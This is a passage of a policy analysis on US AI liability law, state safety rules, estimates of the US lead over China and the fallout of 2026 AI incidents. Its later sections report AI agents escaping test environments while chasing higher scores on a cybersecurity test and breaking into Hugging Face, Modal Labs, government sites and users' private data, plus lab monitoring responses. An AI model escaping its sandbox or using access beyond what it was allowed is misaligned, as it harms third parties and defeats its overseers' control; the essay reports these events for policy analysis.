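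*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. It also doubts that such an indirect signal would make developers more careful. Juries would have to estimate how closely a minor accident is linked to a catastrophe that has never occurred. If one jury put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 in the example above, the award would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. Using punitive damages to address liability's weakness against catastrophes therefore makes liability less predictable, which worsens the problem raised in the reply.

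Another problem is that developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without reducing the underlying danger. Weil accepts this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would tie the damages closely to small harms that become rarer only when the catastrophic risk falls too, though choosing those harms would be hard. His longer paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), also considers other policies that might fill the gaps liability leaves.

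### The moratorium and the bills in Congress

The 2025 moratorium would probably not have affected most ordinary lawsuits. The House text included civil liability among the requirements states could not impose on AI, but it exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable systems. Negligence law applies to everyone, so the hospital with the deleted records could probably still have sued. But a state law that imposed strict liability only on frontier developers would have been unenforceable for ten years. The later Cruz–Blackburn compromise would have protected general laws only if they did not burden AI unduly or disproportionately, which would have given developers a new argument against large verdicts.

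While the Senate was considering the moratorium, Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. It would make a developer immune from lawsuits over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the product's limitations and the instructions that shape its behavior, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way it can fail. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. Reckless developers would get no protection. The bill has little bearing on catastrophes. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction.

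Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, after parents had testified to a Senate subcommittee about harm to their children. The bill would expand liability by treating AI systems as products. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. State attorneys general could sue as well. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that the bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law, which no developer could have planned for.

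The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so developers would still face differing state rules on top of the federal one. It would also require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States, presumably so that Americans could sue them. Chinese companies that sold AI to Americans could then face the same lawsuits as their American rivals, but collecting damages from a company with no American assets would be much harder.

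Congress has passed neither bill, but lawmakers kept proposing liability rules in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. In October, Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

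The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act draft, which Hashim and colleagues call ambitious, covers only a model's unintended actions against third parties, so it seems to avoid much of the objection about misuse. The clearest case would be an agent that broke into another company's computers during a test. If a criminal used a model to break in, the model would have done what its user intended, so the developer might owe nothing under this provision. Harder cases would fall in between, such as an agent that hacked a competitor because its user had told it to win a contract. California is already suing OpenAI under existing law over a break-in by its agents, so a court may rule on a developer's responsibility before Congress acts.

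## Whether lighter rules preserve the lead over China

How much a month's delay matters depends on the size of the US lead. In 2026, published estimates ranged from a few weeks to nine months, partly because people defined the lead differently. Usually they meant how long the best Chinese models on the market take to match the best American ones. The gap between the best unreleased models may be larger, but outsiders cannot test them. Some analysts instead compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A country with the best models can also trail its rival in adoption by the rest of the world.

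### Estimates of the lead

Sacks gave no method for the six-to-nine-month lead he cited in June 2026, but his figure fits a US government evaluation from that spring. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) used all the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that the difference between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked level with models only two months old.

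The choice of tests explains much of that difference. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

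The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka estimates a much shorter lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November, although neither it nor the closed model had changed. Under this method the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so an estimate made just after a Chinese release will make the lead look short.

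The lead also varies by field. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. The two organizations tested different models on different tasks, so these figures don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

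| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and public US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
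| Raschka, December 2026 | Open-weight and public closed models, general ability | 3 months |

The American lead is probably longer if unreleased models are counted. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for a limited group of companies on 7 April 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports that Anthropic's employees had been able to use a version since 24 February. The analyst estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, which reached the public in June. If so, Anthropic may have had a model that capable three and a half months before most of its customers did. Chinese labs may also hold models back.

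All these estimates are of past lags, and China may take longer to match today's best American model. In July, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores on Epoch AI's index and predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. China may catch up sooner than that. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 when its weights came out in November, about seven months after the Mythos announcement, though the two indexes are not interchangeable.

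Adoption depends less on how many months ahead American models are. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that they trailed American ones in performance and adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. Price is one attraction. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60 percent of the price. Reliable access matters too. Kahn notes that after Washington restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June, the British government began to study how losing access to American models would affect Britain's economy.

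### What Kimi K3 showed

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap between US and Chinese models had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as reported in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, guessed that the gap was three to five months.

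They could disagree so widely because K3's abilities were uneven. scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's main index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and to agents that carry out tasks. On Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The day after the launch, Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots". According to Axios, his two examples were bans on new data centers and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Neither can have had much effect on the models of July 2026, because mandatory approval was still a proposal and a data center that a county refuses this year would have been used to train later models.

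Few rules were in force. California's SB 53 did not delay any release, the New York and Colorado laws had not taken effect, and the testing under Trump's June order was voluntary. The federal restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that month also cannot explain the gap that analysts measured. K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on one index and between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on the other, and all four of those American models had come out before the government stepped in on 12 June.

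The timing of China's progress also counts against Sacks's explanation. By scaling01's rough estimate, leading Chinese labs began improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index between August and October 2025, before SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

Sacks's argument is stronger if legal uncertainty made American labs cautious. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic held back their most capable models because they did not know how the government would treat models with strong cyber or weapons-related abilities. The events of June make that plausible. But Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos Preview in April, two months before the directive, and a lab can keep using a withheld model in its own research. Sacks may also have meant his post mainly as a warning about future approval rules. In that case, K3 supports his claim that the lead is short, but it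 doesn't show how much harm such rules would do.

### Chips, money and copying

Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, built K3 with surprisingly few resources. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing capacity for AI. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. A week before K3's launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

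Interconnects offers several explanations. Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, so they can devote more of their chips to training. Moonshot reports that its new design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of the same computing power as the previous Kimi model did, and part of that design builds on public academic work. It also costs less to follow than to lead, because the leader has already shown which ideas work. All of this would have helped Moonshot regardless of what American law required.

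Export controls on chips complicate the case for lighter rules, because they are rules meant to protect the US lead. They cost American firms money (Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in one quarter). Abiri thinks they have largely failed, because scarcity pushed Chinese developers toward more efficient methods. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which the controls cover, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, weak enforcement of the controls helped Moonshot more than any burden on American developers did.

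Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. The Decoder sees some support for this in K3's weakness at hacking. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a company copying Claude's answers would collect few examples of it. The testers switched those filters off for the American models.

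If that is the reason, an American safety measure preserved part of the American lead. But Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less on hacking, and the timing casts doubt on the accusation that it copied Fable 5. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3 and was unavailable for about half of that time, so Moonshot had roughly 18 days to copy it. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Lambert thinks that distillation contributed relatively little.

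Anyone who stole a model's weights would have the model itself, so a theft could erase a lead of any length overnight. SB 53's model security requirements help preserve the lead to the extent that they prevent such thefts.

People and electricity affect the lead over a longer period. By one count that Abiri cites, 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China, so American immigration policy affects which country they work in. China is also adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, so Sacks's complaint about data-center bans may look stronger in a few years than it did in July.

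### China's own rules

Sacks says that China will not adopt the same constraints as the United States, but it has adopted others. Since August 2023, companies have needed a government security assessment and a registration before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. They must also keep the output within the state's political limits. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. No American statute requires this kind of government clearance before a company releases a chatbot.

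Baidu's ERNIE Bot is the usual example of Chinese regulation delaying an AI product. Abiri reports that regulators held it back for roughly six months, but most of that wait came before there was a settled procedure to follow. Baidu unveiled the chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August, two weeks after the new rules took effect. By early September, 11 companies had approval, and by March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services. According to Abiri, most leading models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

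Abiri uses ERNIE Bot to show that Chinese companies bear heavy burdens, and the later approvals to show that oversight need not slow anyone down. Both claims can be true, but of different years. The later approvals matter more for the race in 2026, and they suggest that registration now delays Chinese labs only slightly.

The rules also leave much AI development unregulated. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a lab can train a model, use it internally or offer it only to foreigners without the assessment. The assessment focuses largely on political content and social stability. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. American safety advocates want constraints such as a rule against models helping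 with cyberattacks, and China either had no such rule or did not enforce it on K3.

The premise that Chinese firms escape the burden of regulation is wrong in general but, at least for now, roughly right about tests for catastrophic risk. Lambert infers from Xi Jinping's public support for open-source AI that Beijing does not yet consider current models very dangerous, and he expects it to act if that view changes. American labs already do much of their safety testing voluntarily. scaling01 guesses that the real American lead could be another month longer than it appears because American labs test more thoroughly. Repealing state laws would not recover that month unless the companies also decided to test less.

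### Abiri's three assumptions

In "Mutually Assured Deregulation," Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against trading safety rules for speed, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He says the trade makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules cause enough delay to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than hurried, lightly governed release takes away. He warns that if each country drops its rules for fear of the other, both end up less safe.

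Abiri's evidence against a durable lead is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap narrowed from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. He also cites a 280-fold fall in the price of running a model of a given quality over about two years, along with leaks, open publication and researchers who change jobs.

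However, benchmark scores are a poor guide to how many months one country is ahead. The best models were near the top of the scale on MMLU by then, so their scores would have been close even if some were much better than others. Measured in months, the lead has shrunk but persisted. Chinese models keep reaching the American level of several months before, but American labs have better models by that point. A lead can therefore last for years even though no single model stays ahead for long.

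The shortness of the lead can also count against Abiri. A one-month delay uses up a ninth of a nine-month lead but a third of a three-month one. If each month ahead is worth about the same, in sales or in military advantage, a month's delay loses the same amount however long the lead is. But if most of the value goes to whoever first reaches some decisive capability, even a modest delay could change the winner when the lead is short. Abiri replies that rivals would soon have the same capability anyway. That holds for most commercial abilities, but Sacks and others who expect a decisive breakthrough would not accept it.

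Abiri cites evidence from other industries that good regulation can speed up innovation. The British financial regulator's "sandbox," which lets selected firms test new products under supervision, cut authorization time by 40 percent, and firms that entered it raised 15 percent more money. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. He also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help the market grow.

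Much of this is weak evidence about frontier AI. The investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. The sandbox made an existing approval process faster, so it doesn't show that having an approval process is faster than having none. The same is true of Abiri's figures for new drugs. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for reviews, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. That is still longer than any estimate of the lead in the table above, so an AI agency that took as long would have the effect Sacks fears.

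Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks the most. He reasonably concludes that a rule's design matters more than its existence. That conclusion fits the difference between SB 53 and a long pre-release review, but it fits less well with his broader claim that the tradeoff between safety and speed is not real.

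**A net gain in security.** Abiri argues that racing without safeguards makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to build later. Most of these dangers cross borders, so winning the race gives little protection from them. But American rules cannot control what a Chinese lab releases, and Abiri underrates the defensive value of being ahead. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. A lead of four to seven months is valuable for this, even though it is temporary.

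This gives the US a reason to stay ahead, but not necessarily to release models sooner. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of companies first so they could find and patch flaws in critical software. Delaying the public release did not harm that work and kept the model away from attackers for longer.

### The European comparison

Opponents of AI regulation often point to Europe, which has strict technology laws and few leading technology companies. The best evidence that the laws did damage comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

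*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the European Union with those in the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to American startups, European ones closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller. The second figure is presumably the source of the 40 percent cut in Common Sense Institute's study of Colorado. The comparison controls for worldwide swings in investment, but it can exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved money to the United States, because each million dollars moved widens the difference by two million. The data also cover only about four months after the law took effect, when investors were still unsure how regulators would enforce it.

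*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The larger loss came from apps that were never launched, some of which would probably have succeeded, since developers cannot tell in advance which apps will. Using a model of the market, the paper estimates that the law would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. That estimate does not count any gains in privacy.

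Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, accepts that such laws have costs, especially for small firms, but denies that they explain why Europe is behind. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), as Abiri summarizes it, she blames shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. The timing supports her, because the laws came too late to have caused the gap. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant long before 2018, and American labs led in AI before the EU passed its AI Act in 2024.

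European regulation may still have widened the gap with the US. Bradford's argument is compatible with the GDPR studies, because they measure the effect of one law and she is explaining a difference that built up over decades. American capital markets would probably keep the US from falling behind as Europe has, even under European rules, but those rules would still have economic costs.

The evidence from privacy law applies best to laws like Colorado's original one, which would have put fixed duties on thousands of ordinary businesses. It applies much less to a handful of frontier developers, which can easily afford the paperwork. The GDPR also restricts the use of data, a basic input for many startups, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

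The finding about missing newcomers is the most likely to apply to AI, because today's leading AI companies were small until recently. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and if rules had prevented that, the United States would have a much smaller lead today. SB 53 probably would not have prevented it, because the law exempts small developers from most of its requirements.

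## What the AI accidents of 2026 did to US companies

In 2026, American AI companies had serious accidents while a state safety law for frontier models was in force, so the year is a partial test of whether accidents or rules slow them more. OpenAI lost 25 days of some of its most advanced training because of the accidents, while there is no documented case of a state safety law delaying any company. But the accidents also led to a lawsuit, planned investigations in Europe and new bills in Congress, so they may still slow companies further by leading to regulation.

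### The incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test and also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Hundreds of agents took part. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites, and in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

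One of those websites was a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent breached it in June, but the Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins during its own safety tests in July, and in early August a Meta model got onto the internet and hacked another company. None of these incidents caused any known deaths.

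### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause applied to the newest models intended for release. Kahn dates it to late July, though OpenAI did not give the details until 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

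OpenAI's pause lasted more than two weeks for some of its work and less for the rest. On 18 August its largest planned training run and many experiments with Astra, its next major model, were still on hold. But smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that day. The pause was also partly a response to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules, so the company would probably have slowed down somewhat even if no agent had escaped.

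The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access managed to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

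Together the pauses lasted 25 days, or 9 to 14 percent of a six-to-nine-month lead. The national lead probably shrank by less than that, because it depends on the best American model from any company. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

American models also kept improving. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and five days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored five points higher than Astra on Epoch AI's general index. The best score on that index usually rises by about 14 points a year, or less than three points over the time between the two releases.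 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 later in November.

Some of the delay may not have shown up yet. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones. Liu also quotes online commenters who wondered whether labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders have no good way to tell a safety pause from a failed training run, so the length of a pause is an imperfect measure of how far an accident set a company back.

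A more lasting delay comes from the system OpenAI built to monitor its models during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If it covered everything a lab did, and computing power were the only limit on research, a year's work would take 14.4 months. If it covered a quarter of the computing, the same work would take 12.6 months, a delay of about 18 days every year. OpenAI's real delay depends on how much it monitors, which it has not said. Over several years, monitoring could easily delay OpenAI more than both pauses did.

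### Days lost to accidents and to rules

The best-documented interruptions of 2026 fall into two groups, the pauses that OpenAI imposed on itself and the federal interventions of June.

| Interruption | Who imposed it | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | OpenAI | 14 days | Some training of models intended for release |
| OpenAI's second pause | OpenAI | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
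| Limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 19 days | Customers' access |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | White House | 13 days | Broad release |
| State safety laws | California | None documented | Nothing known |

The comparison is strong evidence against the claim that state safety laws are the main threat to the American lead, but weaker evidence against Sacks's warnings about federal approval. Federal officials held up two companies' products for a total of 32 days, more than the 25 days OpenAI lost to its pauses. The two totals measure different things, because a company can keep doing research with a model that its customers cannot use. Neither federal intervention was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in July.

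California's SB 53 may also have influenced the August pause, since it holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's head of global affairs writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company slows or stops development when its "preparedness framework" requires it. If OpenAI relies on that framework to comply with SB 53, it had a legal reason to slow down once Astra looked dangerous. But OpenAI's account of the pause does not mention the law, and OpenAI had just broken into another company, which makes a possible fine of $1 million a weak motive.

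OpenAI's support for state safety laws suggests that it does not expect them to slow it much, even if its motive is regulatory capture. Lehane writes that the company has supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. On 9 September he endorsed four more California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse.

### Lawsuits, investigations and bills

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A case like this can take years, and so far it has required legal fees and attention from OpenAI more than research time. The larger risk is that a court or settlement will impose conditions on how OpenAI trains its models.

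The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Liu. At that rate, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $800 million, hundreds of times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Some lawyers argue, however, that the act exempts research and so does not cover this kind of testing.

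In Congress, people who already wanted strict AI rules used the accidents to support their case. On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, citing the Hugging Face break-in and the incident at Meta. He threatened to introduce a bill to pause AI development if the companies did not act themselves, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). Such a pause would cost American companies far more than SB 53 could. The three frontier bills now before Congress, none of which has passed, are milder than a pause but much stronger than what members were discussing in June.

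The accidents do not seem to have bothered customers much. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, even though the company had disclosed break-ins of its own. OpenAI's investors were unhappy about slow growth, but the disappointing figures covered April to June, before the Hugging Face attack.

### The September dispute over a slowdown

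On Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as a new willingness to put safety ahead of growth. Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk backed him. Amodei also asked the government for an antitrust waiver, because competitors that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (Free Press Journal) notes that Altman faced the same obstacle when he told OpenAI's staff he hoped to coordinate with other labs.

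The administration was not persuaded. Bessent had said four days earlier that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the people asking for a slowdown were a negative force (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage, and called the campaign politically motivated.

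Sacks answered that the labs could slow down whenever they liked. Bolt (2026) sums this up in the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* as "You Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down". Sacks said that making safe products was a company's basic obligation and that the labs should not ask for an antitrust waiver in return. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted product liability instead of an approval system to restrain the labs.

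He did support some rules. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), he told Bloomberg on 14 September that he favored standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. This position is closer to SB 53 than to a "DMV for AI". Two weeks later, the White House asked companies in its accord to use outside evaluators.

The usual reply to Sacks is that a company which slows down alone loses ground. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Axios compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both rather develop AI slowly than race. If one slows down, the other can take its customers by racing, and if one races, the other falls behind unless it races too.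 Each lab therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get the result they wanted to avoid. Permission to slow down does not change these incentives, but an enforceable agreement might.

OpenAI's experience partly supports each side. It paused twice while its main rival did not, which according to the petition no lab could risk, and by November its best model was roughly level with Anthropic's. So Sacks is right that a large lab can pause for a few weeks. A six-month pause would be a much harder test, and OpenAI now wants shared limits on AI capabilities, partly so that cautious labs do not fall behind. Its proposal of 30 November does not specify who would check that labs obeyed the limits.

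Sacks's answer is also hard to reconcile with his claim that every month counts. A month's delay helps China just as much whether Anthropic chooses it or a regulator imposes it. He could argue that companies are better than officials at judging when a delay is worthwhile, or he may have thought the labs were bluffing about slowing down. Bessent's position is more consistent, since he opposes a pause whoever orders it. But by that logic he would also have had to oppose OpenAI's pauses, and it is hard to see what else the company should have done while its agents were attacking strangers.

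A waiver would not solve the problem of China, because American companies can only make agreements for themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wanted the United States and China to agree on a slowdown. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal called that "a long shot" in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

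### Accidents as a cause of regulation

An AI accident harms American leadership partly by provoking regulation, though people on both sides of the dispute treat accidents and regulation as rival threats. This makes it hard to say which threat is larger, because the answer depends on whether the harm from the provoked rules is attributed to the accident or to regulation.

Suppose an accident would directly shorten the US lead by one month, and would have a 50 percent chance of leading Congress to pass a bad approval law that shortened it by another six. The expected loss from the accident is then four months, one from the damage itself and three from the law. People who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether regulation or accidents are the greater threat, because some will count the three months under regulation and others will count them under accidents.

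They disagree about what to do. Preventing the accident would save all four months, minus the time lost to whatever rules prevented it, while persuading Congress not to overreact would save three months.

Safety advocates prefer prevention. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that resisting regulation to protect competitiveness is self-defeating. He says AI is already unpopular, citing a poll in which 26 percent of voters viewed it positively and 46 percent negatively, and that the longer Congress waits, the more likely it is to act hastily in a crisis. Hasty rules could devastate American companies and still fail to protect people. On this view, a modest law like SB 53 imposes little burden and helps avoid a much worse one.

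Defenders of the reply think people should resist the overreaction. Sacks said in September, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Gavin Baker, the investor who criticized Amodei in August, blamed him for turning the public against AI and worried that this hostility was increasing opposition to data centers and endangering American leadership. If a bad law would cause most of the damage, the people who frighten voters into demanding it are partly responsible. Amodei answered that the public distrusts AI companies because they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that a cheerful marketing campaign would not fix this.

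The history of nuclear power, which CNAS uses to support the disaster argument, is compatible with both views. Better safety at Three Mile Island would have prevented the backlash, and a calmer public response would have kept more reactors under construction. But a government has more control over safety requirements than over how frightened people are after an accident, which seems to me the main weakness of relying on restraint. Defenders of restraint would have to persuade the public after an accident, when people are least willing to listen.

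Prevention also works only if the rules make accidents less likely, and SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One failure does not show that the law is useless, since nobody knows how many accidents it prevented. But a law that puts little burden on developers would still leave the country just as exposed to a backlash if it prevented few accidents. Lehane now wants to require developers to monitor their models for behavior like the Hugging Face break-in, and to notify organizations promptly when a model breaks into their systems. Those duties would address what went wrong in 2026 more directly than a published safety framework does.

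Politicians moved toward regulation partly for reasons other than the accidents. Lehane says OpenAI changed its mind about some of the California bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities, and does not mention the break-ins as a reason. Ramkumar described the hacking incidents, Coxon's warning and the wider fear of advanced AI as adding to one another. He saw growing support for rules in both parties but little agreement on which rules to adopt.

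By December, the federal response still consisted of a voluntary accord and unpassed bills. Defenders of light regulation can take this as a sign that the country can absorb accidents without crippling its AI industry. But these accidents were small compared with the disasters that safety advocates have in mind, and none is known to have come near the frontier laws' threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Congress might respond very differently to an AI system that helped kill several hundred people, and we cannot infer from the events of 2026 how many months the United States would lose.

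## Whether the reply treats rare catastrophes as negligible

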